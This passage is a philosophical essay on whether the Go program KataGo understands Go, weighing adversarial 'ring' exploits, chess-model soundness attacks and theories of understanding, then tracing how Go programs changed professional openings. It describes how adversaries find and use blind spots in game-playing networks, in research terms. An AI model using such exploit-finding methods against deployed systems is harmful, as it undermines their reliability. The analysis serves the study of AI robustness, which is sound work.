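The choice of test can be biased too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) show in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that human bias can distort how we interpret such comparisons. KataGo's mistakes with rings look damning partly because people find rings easy. There must be many kinds of position that KataGo judges correctly and people regularly get wrong, but we call those positions difficult instead of treating the mistakes as evidence that people don't understand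 Go.

The closest experiments on people come from vision. Small pixel changes designed to fool an image classifier can make it label a picture of an elephant as a clock. Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people. In one experiment, people with unlimited time to sort pictures as cats or dogs made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of control pictures that had the same alteration flipped upside down. The alterations in that experiment were fairly large, so they may have caused errors simply by hiding useful parts of the image.

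Three further experiments, each with about 390 people, avoided this problem. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose, for example, the more catlike one, again with no time limit. The changes to each pixel were as small as 2 steps on a scale of 255. People chose the version that the networks scored higher a few percentage points more often than chance. The effect was consistent and grew with the size of the change.

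So these manipulations affect people too, but only by a few percentage points. The effect on the networks is much stronger, and they confidently give the altered picture the wrong label. The participants were also choosing between two versions of the same picture, and there is no sign that they mistook an elephant for a clock.

Other studies have found mixed evidence on how far people and networks agree about adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can reliably predict how a machine will label them. Dujmović and colleagues' *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Neither result means that the images fool people, because a person can predict a machine's mistake without making it.

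Human Go players have blind spots too. Trick plays exploit the simplest ones. These moves are bad against the correct reply but gain a lot against the natural one. Even a strong player can fall for a trick they haven't seen before. They usually lose one corner, and they can learn the refutation in a few minutes.

Standard corner sequences are a better parallel. Teachers taught some of them for generations as fair to both sides, until programs rated them worse for one side and professionals dropped them. Professionals had mostly played others who had learned the same sequences, so nobody punished the mistake. KataGo learned by playing itself, which may have hidden its misjudgement of rings in the same way until an outside opponent exposed it.

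### Which differences remain

The corner sequences show that a community of experts can share a mistake for a very long time and still have the concept of a group. But those mistakes typically lost a few points at most, and people needed programs stronger than any human to find them. KataGo loses dozens of points through the ring mistake, in positions that a novice can check by counting.

KataGo's judgement of rings conflicts with the rules of Go, because the capture rule treats a ring exactly like any other group. This is true even though "elementary" is a human standard, and going once around a ring may be as hard for a network as a thirty-move fight is for us. KataGo was wrong about what makes a group live or die, while the professionals were wrong about which of two reasonable results was slightly better.

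The strongest remaining difference is that people can probably correct the mistake once someone points it out. Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against rings. They report no experiment on this either, but the claim is plausible because the explanation relies on a rule novices already know, that a group with no liberties is removed from the board. KataGo was retrained on a great many rings and still lost to new ones.

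KataGo got the next kind of ring wrong, which a novice who understood the explanation would be unlikely to do. The comparison may seem unfair because nobody can explain anything to KataGo in words, and training examples are a slower way to learn. But its mistake on the next kind of ring is a bigger problem than its slowness.

The frozen test also matters less because KataGo learned from its losses through retraining, though only between versions. Tseng and colleagues suggest a program that also updates itself while adversaries are still looking for an exploit. Such a program would be more like a human player, who can change strategy after one strange defeat. It would be a fairer opponent for the adversary, but it could win by learning to avoid forming rings, without judging them any better.

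After these allowances, I think the comparison is fair enough to support the limited claim that KataGo, at least up to the networks of May 2024, judges endangered rings worse than a competent amateur with time to count. Neither the frozen copy nor the million games accounts for this. The comparison does not show that people lack similar weaknesses, because nobody has searched for them in a professional with comparable effort.

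## Do the exploits show that the program does not understand Go?

KataGo's trouble with rings is the basis of a short argument that it does not understand Go:

1. Whoever understands Go has the concept of a group.
2. Whoever has that concept applies it to rings as well as to other shapes.
3. KataGo persistently fails to apply it to rings.
4. So KataGo does not understand Go.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and there is strong evidence that KataGo persistently fails on rings, at least for networks up to May 2024. But KataGo lacks the concept only in the strict sense, which requires judging the safety of groups of any shape, and someone might understand Go without being able to do that. In a looser sense, having the concept requires only recognising groups and judging nearly all of them correctly. Anyone who understands Go surely has the concept in this looser sense, but a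 player who gets rings wrong might have it too.

A critic has to use the same sense, loose or strict, in both premises. A critic who uses the strict sense has to show that understanding Go requires being able to judge ring-shaped groups, and whether it does depends on what understanding is.

### Published verdicts

A contributor to *Human Beats Top Go Computer*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, writes that the top Go programs "don't understand the simple concept of a group of stones". The contributor thinks that the programs' huge networks encode many surface patterns, which creates an illusion of understanding. The claim is defensible if "concept" has its strict sense. The explanation fits the evidence less well, because Du found that Leela Zero's network detects a ladder breaker many points away, which surface patterns would not let it do.

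The psychologist Gary Marcus expresses a doubt instead in *David beats Go-liath*. He had always wondered whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on massive data. After Pelrine's wins, he wrote that we can never be sure such systems can extend what they know to new circumstances, and that "deep learning" refers to the layers in a network and does not entail conceptual depth. That is right, but a particular network might have acquired some conceptual depth anyway. Marcus also quotes a November 2022 message from Adam Gleave, one of the attack's inventors, saying that his team first composed a position by hand that KataGo completely misjudged, and that it was not hard to find an attack after that.

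Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the attack paper, has sometimes gone further than Marcus. In the Financial Times report, which The Lowdown Blog's *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature* (2023) reposted, he said that such systems can "understand" only specific situations they have been exposed to before. Taken literally, this is not true of KataGo. Go has so many possible positions that nearly every game soon reaches one that has never occurred before, and KataGo plays almost all of these better than a professional would. The remark is more plausible if it refers to kinds of situation, since training on some rings did not prepare KataGo for others.

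That July, in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) made the more careful claim that the superhuman performance of deep-learning systems "may sometimes be illusory" because they may fail to generalise beyond their training data. As an example, he said that an "average human player" could beat the Go programs. Pelrine is much better than average but still far weaker than KataGo. In slides from May, *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) had rated Pelrine at about 2,300, the human champion at 3,800 and the bot that Pelrine beat at 5,200. On the Elo scale, a player with a 2,900-point lead should win about 18 million games for every loss, but Pelrine won 14 games out of 15.

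Given these ratings, "illusory" is too strong a word for KataGo's record against professionals. KataGo does beat them, and its rating still predicts its results against anyone who doesn't use an exploit. But people were wrong to assume that a player who beats every professional must also beat every amateur.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the researchers' summary for general readers, is about robustness and makes no claim about understanding. It concludes that KataGo can surpass top professionals in typical situations while doing worse than an amateur in some worst-case ones. It adds that capable systems often learn representations that break down under attack. The experiments support this conclusion about robustness best, because it requires no theory of understanding.

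The programmer Bram Cohen takes a middle position in *The weakness of AI Go programs*. He thinks that Go programs have extraordinarily good intuition, meaning that they can tell who is ahead from the look of a position, but that they lack logic. He sees the exploits as bad cases of a general limitation in how the programs work, rather than a single bug that someone could patch. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a change of view, from certainty that programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly, because Go is so simple, to the conclusion after the attacks that they had learned something similar but less robust.

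### Understanding as reliable ability

On the simplest account, understanding Go means being able to play it well and reliably. In his testimony, Russell says the field of AI early on adopted a definition of this type for intelligence, under which machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Intelligence and understanding are different, but if understanding were defined similarly, it would be a matter of degree and would depend on the situations the machine is likely to face.

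Suppose one opponent in a thousand uses the ring attack and beats KataGo nine times out of ten, and KataGo beats everyone else. KataGo then wins 99.91% of its games. If all thousand use the attack, KataGo wins 10%. The program is the same in both cases, so anyone who holds this account has to say which opponents count.

One answer is that they don't, because an ability only has to work in normal conditions. A good driver who skids on spilled oil still knows how to drive. This defence is weaker for KataGo, because a Go opponent is supposed to look for weaknesses. Training a network on a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo is abnormal, but the exploit no longer requires this. Since 2023, a strong amateur has been able to study the attack and use it in an ordinary game with no computer help.

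On this account, the exploits matter because they reduce the range of opponents against whom KataGo is reliable. Against the rest, it still plays better than any person. If understanding required reliable play against every possible opponent, no human player would understand Go either. So on this account KataGo understands Go very well, with an exception that matters more as more people learn the attack.

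### Understanding as a grasp of dependence

Many philosophers think ability is too weak a requirement for understanding, because a person can get the right results without seeing why they are right. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), describes understanding as a grasp of how one thing depends on another. Someone who has this grasp can anticipate how changing one would affect the other.

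In Go, a group's life depends on its liberties, its eyes and the strength of its neighbours, not on whether its stones form a closed loop. The minimal pairs of Wang and colleagues are a good test of whether KataGo grasps this, because they change the loop but keep the liberties and safety of every group fixed. KataGo's evaluation changed when it should have stayed the same. In actual games KataGo makes the opposite error, hardly changing its evaluation as the ring loses its liberties one by one. By this standard KataGo has a faulty grasp of what the safety of large rings depends on, although its results in ordinary fights show that it tracks many other dependencies correctly.

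Alison Hills sets a higher standard in *Understanding Why* (2016). To understand why something is so, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They must also be able to infer the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in that case and in similar ones. KataGo fails the requirements about explanation whether or not anyone exploits it. The Go teacher in Lantz's interview says KataGo was more useful for teaching than earlier programs because players can read and learn from its estimates in points. But an estimate gives only the value of a move, and players have to work out the reasons themselves.

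The exploits are evidence that KataGo fails the requirement about similar cases. It draws the conclusion "this group is in danger" from "this group is running out of liberties" for almost every shape of group, but fails to when the group forms a large ring. Someone who accepts all of Hills's requirements can already conclude, without the exploits, that KataGo does not understand Go. For someone who drops the requirements about explanation, perhaps because they seem to exclude animals and young children, the exploits are among the best evidence for that conclusion.

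How much the failure matters depends on how much someone can get wrong about a subject and still understand it. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), allows errors about peripheral matters but not about central ones. Rings seem peripheral because large, dangerous ones appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. But the principle that KataGo gets wrong, that a group dies when it runs out of liberties, is about as central as any in Go.

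Catherine Elgin is more lenient. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), she describes a young child who thinks humans descended from apes, while biologists think humans and the other great apes share an ancestor. The child is wrong about something central but has some understanding of evolution, which can improve. Elgin's example fits KataGo better than Kvanvig's distinction does, because KataGo's mistake concerns a central principle but shows up only in rare cases.

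An invented case from accounting has the same structure. An accountant values groups of companies that own shares in each other by starting at the bottom of the chain of ownership and passing assets upwards. She gets nearly every total right, but in one group in a thousand the ownership runs in a circle, and she counts the same assets three times without noticing. The error is serious, and she should not audit groups with circular ownership. Most people would still say that she understands accounting and has misunderstood something about it. Unlike KataGo, she would probably correct the mistake at once if a colleague explained it.

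Cohen's explanation for KataGo's difficulty also concerns dependence. A person can work out a local fight, finding for example that a group needs six more moves to escape capture, and use the result to reassess the whole board. KataGo's search and network stay separate while it plays, so what the search finds in one corner doesn't change how the network evaluates the next position.

This matters most when the result depends on several local fights together. If Black and White have three independent sequences of five moves to play, a person can count each one and add the results, because the order doesn't matter. A search that treats each order as a separate line has $15!/(5!)^3 = 756{,}756$ ways to interleave the sequences. This could be why a person who counts can see the danger to a ring many moves before a search finds it.

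Cohen's account leaves out training, during which KataGo's network does adjust to what its search finds, but slowly. Wu describes this process for rings in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum. The network first learns to judge the final positions, in which the ring is about to die. Later networks can then use those judgements to learn about slightly earlier positions, and it takes several generations to learn about positions early enough for KataGo to save the group. A person makes the same connection in one game. If understanding includes the ability to work out a new dependence during a game, KataGo lacks that ability for rings, and probably for much else.

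### Searle and conscious understanding

Some philosophers deny that a computer can understand anything just by running a program. The best-known argument is John Searle's, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to match the characters to other characters, which he passes back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

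Searle applied the argument to chess in *I Married a Computer* (1999), a review of a book by Ray Kurzweil. In this version, the man doesn't know how to play chess, and the symbols he receives stand for positions. With a good enough rulebook he wins, and people outside the room wrongly think he understands the game. The same argument would apply to Go. Given an enormous amount of time, the man could do KataGo's arithmetic by hand without finding out that he was playing a game.

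If Searle is right, KataGo would not understand Go even if nobody could beat it, so the exploits add nothing to the case against its understanding. Critics who present the exploits as a discovery about KataGo's understanding must therefore disagree with Searle to some extent, because they treat how a program plays as evidence of whether it understands.

Many philosophers disagree with Searle. According to the "systems reply", the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His opponents say that the man would then just contain a second system, which does understand Chinese.

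Another reply to Searle is that we credit other people with understanding because of what they do, so we should do the same for a machine that behaves identically. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, whereas the exploits show that KataGo handles rings worse than an amateur does. The reply therefore can't be used to credit KataGo with understanding rings. This helps the critic a little, but it doesn't help to settle whether Searle is right.

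### Degrees and domains

Go players routinely speak of understanding as a matter of degree, and say that a person understands some parts of the game better than others. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu describes a newer network as improving in its understanding of ring positions, though he thinks it is probably still quite exploitable. He may be using the word casually, but his usage fits the evidence from retraining, in which KataGo learned to handle some rings before others.

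Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer defend something like this view in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They report a survey in which researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. They suggest that there may be different modes of understanding, suited to different problems, and that a science of intelligence should work out the strengths and limits of each. On this view, asking which parts of Go KataGo understands, and in what way, is more informative than asking whether it understands Go.

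Mitchell is not generally lenient towards game-playing programs. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she discusses a program that learned to play the video game Breakout better than people do, but did very badly after experimenters moved the paddle a few pixels up the screen. She takes this as a sign that it had not learned the concepts people use to describe the game, such as a paddle. KataGo's failure is more damning in one respect, because nobody changed the game. But the change to Breakout ruined the program's play altogether, while KataGo plays well until a ring appears.

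*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, draws on studies of what happens inside the networks to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that connects the different appearances of a thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that produces many facts, so that the model no longer has to memorise them separately. For example, a model has principled understanding of addition if it has found a method for adding instead of memorising a table of sums.

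Beckmann and Queloz write about language models, but their levels of understanding can be applied to Go. Leela Zero has a channel that recognises ladder breakers, which may count as conceptual understanding, at least for one diagonal direction. KataGo keeps track of which groups are in danger in ordinary fights, but not reliably once a ring forms. If Wu is right that the network adds up liberties along a chain of stones, it has found a principle that works for chains but not for loops. His hypothesis is unconfirmed, so the claim that KataGo has principled understanding of liberties is equally tentative.

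Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models often use several mechanisms side by side for one task, some principled and some crude, which is a reason to expect gaps that would look bizarre in a person. A human player applies the same idea of a liberty to rings of all sizes, while KataGo may have one mechanism for small rings and another for large ones.

### Is adversarial failure a good test?

An average score can hide a serious misunderstanding, because the questions that would reveal it may be rare. An adversary looks for those questions. A recent experiment on chess shows how far scores on such questions can fall below the average.

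Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 language-model-style networks on records of chess games. The input to each network was only a list of moves, which it learned to continue. Some networks trained just to predict the next move in the record. Others trained on the full set of legal moves at each turn, on the extra task of reporting where the pieces stood, or on both. The question was whether they had picked up the rules. The researchers call a model sound if it never continues a legal game with an illegal move. Formally, let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

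$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ after which at least one legal move exists.

To look for violations, a simple attacker played White against the model, made only legal moves, and won if the model ever replied with an illegal one. The most effective attacker chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The table shows how often different ways of choosing White's moves succeeded against models trained on random legal games in the standard way, by predicting the next move in the record.

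| How White chooses among its legal moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move the model itself thinks most likely | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| At random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| The move the model thinks least likely | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

More training greatly reduced the chess models' errors when White played as they expected, but it hardly helped against the strongest attacker. KataGo has a similar gap between ordinary games and games against an adversary, but the chess models fail at something more basic, because they break the rules. KataGo's ordinary code enforces the rules, including the removal of captured stones, so KataGo is wrong only about what will follow from the rules. The chess models also differ from KataGo in choosing each move without any search.

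None of the 24 models was sound, but that alone is little evidence about understanding, because a single illegal move makes a model unsound and human players occasionally leave their king in check. The success rates are more informative because they show that the errors are easy to provoke in almost every game.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the models use a picture of the board. Probes, which are simple classifiers like those that Tomlin, He and Klein trained on Go networks, can often read the position of the pieces from a chess model's activations. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that the network has an internal model of the game. So another attacker chose the moves that made the probe's picture most wrong. If the model relied on that picture, it should then have made more illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this attacker succeeded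 in 54.1% of games, less often than one that moved at random. The researchers conclude that the board recovered by the probe plays no causal role in choosing the next move in most of their models. On the dependence account, information that a network holds but doesn't use can't count as grasp, and an attack can reveal that the information is unused, which a probe can't do.

Tests of understanding also rest on assumptions about who is taking them, as Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good exam catches all of them. If a machine can misunderstand in other ways, it can pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a "potemkin", after the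 fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, language models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but did much worse when they had to use them. One model explained a rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't.

Beating professionals shows that a human player knows when groups die, because anyone who was wrong about this would lose to professionals long before they met a large ring. KataGo beats professionals despite a misunderstanding that no strong human player has, so its record against them doesn't prove that it has the concept of a group in the strict sense.

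The exploits don't show that KataGo knows as little about groups as a beginner. A human who let a huge ring of stones die without noticing would almost certainly be a beginner who also misjudged ordinary groups, so in people we can infer general ignorance from that mistake. We can't make the same inference about KataGo, because it makes the mistake without the general ignorance.

Cameron Buckner raises a different doubt about adversarial tests in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He starts from an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who altered pictures slightly so that a network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a human, every label in the training set looked mistaken, yet the new network did far better than chance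 on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them. If so, some of the networks' apparent mistakes are responses to real features of the world.

Buckner doesn't conclude that the networks are right. He says the patterns may be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. Flare comes from the way light interacts with the camera. Viewers who don't know this may mistake it for a glowing object in the scene, while those who do can discount it or even use it to work out where the sun was.

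The rules of Go determine whether a ring dies, and the rings in question die, which rules out the possibility that KataGo detects something real that people miss. This possibility is harder to rule out for images, where people decide what counts as a cat. The comparison with lens flare fits better, because if the network counts liberties repeatedly around a loop, its confidence in a ring is a by-product of how it processes the board. A professional who studies with KataGo can learn to ignore its estimate when a large ring is in danger without distrusting its other estimates.

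People make similar errors. In some optical illusions, for example, two equal lines look unequal, but nobody concludes that people don't understand length. However, a person who suspects an illusion can measure the lines, and KataGo has no comparable way to check its judgment.

An adversarial failure is better evidence about understanding if it is systematic, the right answer follows easily from the subject's basic principles, and the failure persists when the system has more time and training. The ring failure does well on all three counts. The gift attack is weaker evidence because a little more search prevents it, and the passing trick is weaker still because it depends on a scoring convention. But even the ring failure is evidence only about what the test requires, which is a small part of Go.

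### The all-or-nothing premise

The ring failure shows, without any controversial theory of understanding, that KataGo did not understand Go completely up to its May 2024 networks, because it was wrong about when some groups die. It also shows that KataGo's understanding, if it has any, is unlike a human's, since no human who is so strong in ordinary play makes such an error.

The conclusion that KataGo does not understand Go at all requires the further premise that anyone who gets something so basic wrong understands nothing about the subject. Elgin's child and the invented accountant are counterexamples to this premise, unless basic concepts are special in some way.

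A critic might say that judgements about the safety of groups are special because almost every other judgement in Go depends on them. If KataGo's method for judging safety is wrong, then even its correct judgements are correct for the wrong reasons, as when a stopped clock happens to show the right time, and no number of them would amount to understanding.

This is a good argument against a program that has only memorised shapes, but it is weaker against one that works as Wu suggests. As long as a chain of stones doesn't close into a ring, such a program's running total of the chain's liberties is right for the right reason, and it would change correctly if a liberty disappeared. The error therefore doesn't spread to the program's other judgements, though this reply depends on Wu's hypothesis about the network.

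A critic could also drop the all-or-nothing premise and argue from the number of failures. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training would remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The second possibility would make it much more plausible that KataGo's strength comes from something shallower than understanding.

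The later attacks fall between these possibilities. Researchers found a weakness in every official network they attacked, which we would not expect if the program had only one or two bugs. But nearly all the attacks that still worked when KataGo examined thousands of positions per move involved the same kind of shape, a large ring. Nobody has found a comparable failure in the ordinary fights, invasions and endgames that make up most of Go, though the searches for one have used far less computing power than KataGo's training did.

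## New strategies that came from Go programs

The kind of program that misjudges large rings has also taught professionals better ways to play the opening. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Lasting changes in play, first by programs and then across the profession, are stronger evidence than one surprising move, and game records make those changes measurable.

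### What counts as new and good

A move is new if it creates a sequence that appears in no earlier recorded game. A computer can check this because databases record professional games move by move. The databases leave out most amateur games and everything that professionals tried in private and rejected, so "new" here means new to recorded professional play.

A new move is interesting only if it is also good, because a move chosen at random is usually new. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that 99% of professional games had departed from all earlier recorded games by move 21, and more than half had done so before move 10.

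Two ways to measure how good a move is are game results and a much stronger-than-human program's estimate of how far the move changes the chance of winning. Results don't depend on any program's estimates, but they reflect whole games and rarely isolate the effect of one move. The program's estimate isolates the move but depends on the program's accuracy. KataGo's estimates are poor when a large ring of stones is in danger, but that hardly ever happens in the first few dozen moves, where most of the new strategies appeared.

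### What AlphaGo Zero played in the corners

Go games usually start in the corners, where a player needs the fewest stones to enclose territory. Players call the standard sequences there joseki.

AlphaGo Zero, the model for KataGo's design, also trained without human games, so it had no joseki to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tracked its corner play over about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. Five joseki common among professionals appeared during training. The corner sequence the program played most often was a weak move after 10 hours, and after 47 hours it was an invasion at the "3-3 point" in a form that professionals also played. Later the program preferred a variation of the invasion that was not in the human repertoire.

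AlphaGo Zero also avoided some human habits. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, on the enthusiasts' site 361points, shows a traditional wedging move that never occurs in the program's published games. The move is used in corners where one player has approached a stone from both sides. The published games are a small sample, so the program may have played the move at some point in training.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero's play as a whole was therefore extremely strong, but these scores don't show that each new corner sequence was better than the one it replaced.

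A Go program can also play better while predicting human moves less accurately. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as their self-taught one, to predict the moves of human players. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

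AlphaGo Zero learned things in an odd order by human standards. It understood ladders much later in training than the researchers expected. So a program can be worse than a beginner at one basic tactic while it is working out the elements of expert play.

### The early invasion of the corner

The 3-3 invasion is the clearest example of a change that reached professional play. Players name a point near a corner by its distance from the two nearest edges. If Black has a stone on the 4-4 point, White can invade by playing on the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. Black blocks on one side and White extends on the other. After a few more moves, White has a small living group in the corner, worth about ten points, and Black has a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

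Players had long known this invasion, but teachers advised against it early in the game. When the board is nearly empty, Black can use the wall in almost any direction, to build territory or to attack, and most players thought this was worth much more than White's ten points. Teachers usually advised waiting until other stones had reduced the wall's value.

In some of its online games of January 2017, AlphaGo Master invaded the corner while most of the board was still empty. White traditionally followed the invasion with extra moves along the second line, which secured the corner but prompted Black to repair the gaps in Black's wall. Programs often skipped these moves and played elsewhere first. This made the wall less valuable, because it still had gaps and Black had lost the first move elsewhere. Professionals soon adopted the early invasion, and it is now routine.

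Here the new strategy was to play an old move at a different time and with a shorter sequence, which made the move good in a situation where experts had thought it bad.

### Professional moves before and after 2016

Shin and colleagues measured how far professional play changed in general. They took 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that people learn most from programs in that part. For each position they had KataGo choose its own best move, and they simulated 10,000 continuations per decision. They then scored the human move with a "decision quality index":

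$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

Here $w_{\text{KataGo}}$ and $w_{\text{human}}$ are the estimated chances of winning, in per cent, after KataGo's move and after the human's. If the chance is 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the professional's, the professional scores 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. As more games are played, new sequences should appear later, so scores should gradually fall.

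Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Novelty, which had been drifting downward, jumped at about the same time. The table shows how the two are related, giving the average quality of moves relative to familiar moves before 2016–17. The averages are calculated from the study's regression, which controls for differences between players and between stages of the game.

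| | Familiar moves | First new move of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before superhuman Go programs appeared, a professional who played a move not found in recorded games lost about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance by doing so. Afterwards the loss was about 0.1 points. New moves improved much more than familiar ones, though on average they remained slightly worse.

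Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to roughly 18 points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved. That is enough to turn an even game into a clear advantage.

Memorising the programs' moves can't be the whole explanation for the change in professionals' play. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose for moves 21 to 50, by which time almost every position is new to the players. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. The rise in novelty was almost the same when the researchers added 600,000 moves by a program to the record, dated just before the change.

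The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the extra novelty caused the extra quality. Players who study with programs will also tend to choose moves that programs rate highly, so a program's rating of their play would rise even where such ratings are mistaken. KataGo is so much stronger than people in ordinary play that this probably accounts for little of the improvement, but a second check by a program trained in a different way would help.

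### Better openings, but fewer of them

Later research supports the main finding. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a study of nearly 750,000 moves, in which professionals made better decisions when they used strategies that a program suggested.

Some of the same researchers studied corner play in *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting begins, and compared play before and after February 2017, when the public first got access to a strong program, Leela. The pattern that became the most popular rose from a share of about 0% before that date to 18.7% soon afterwards. Four of the five most popular patterns of the later period had previously been rare, and the patterns that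 had been popular before quickly fell out of use.

Play also became less varied. The four most common patterns together made up 8% to 13% of play for about 15 years, and then up to 37%. The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

This seems to conflict with Shin and colleagues' finding that novelty increased, but they follow the order of moves over the whole board, while Choi and colleagues look at one corner. Players can use the same few corner patterns and still depart early from previously recorded games, for example by invading a corner sooner or playing the corners in a different order. The rise in novelty is therefore not evidence that professionals' corner play became more varied or inventive. Much of the change was a switch from one shared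 repertoire to another.

The strongest players changed most. By 2021, ten patterns covered 66.8% of corner play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that this is because programs can show that a pattern is better but not why, so only very skilled players can work out how to follow it up. This is plausible, though the top players may also have spent more time studying with programs.

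### Teaching grandmasters what a program knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn new ideas from a chess program in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that separated the plans its search chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if training on examples of it helped a weaker version of the network, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. It also had to fit positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. According to the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to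 44%. Each grandmaster solved 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so together they answered about 13 of 52 correctly before and 24 afterwards, and the last grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move, and the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. The results are still some evidence that the program's unusual plans follow patterns that experts can learn from examples, since studying isolated oddities would not have helped with new positions.

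### Network, search and reasons

The evidence on new strategies doesn't show whether they come from the network's judgement or from search. Silver and colleagues tracked how often corner sequences appeared in games where the program examined 1,600 continuations per move, so the sequences could have come from either. In a tournament with five seconds per move, they rated the full AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo and its network without search at 3,055, so most of its superiority over people depended on looking ahead.

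During training, the network's contribution is hard to separate from the search's, because the network learns to imitate the search. Chance also plays a part. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the next move, with a weight of one quarter, so that it would sometimes try moves to which the network gave a low probability. If the network gives a corner move a probability of 0.001 and the noise for that move is 0.2, the search starts with 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.05, which is fifty times as high. If the move turns out well, the search returns to it, and training raises the network's own probability for it. After enough games, the network might give a high probability, without any search, to a move that was first played because of noise. Researchers could use KataGo's published networks to trace this for a particular sequence, by comparing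 the network's probability with the search's choice at successive stages of training.

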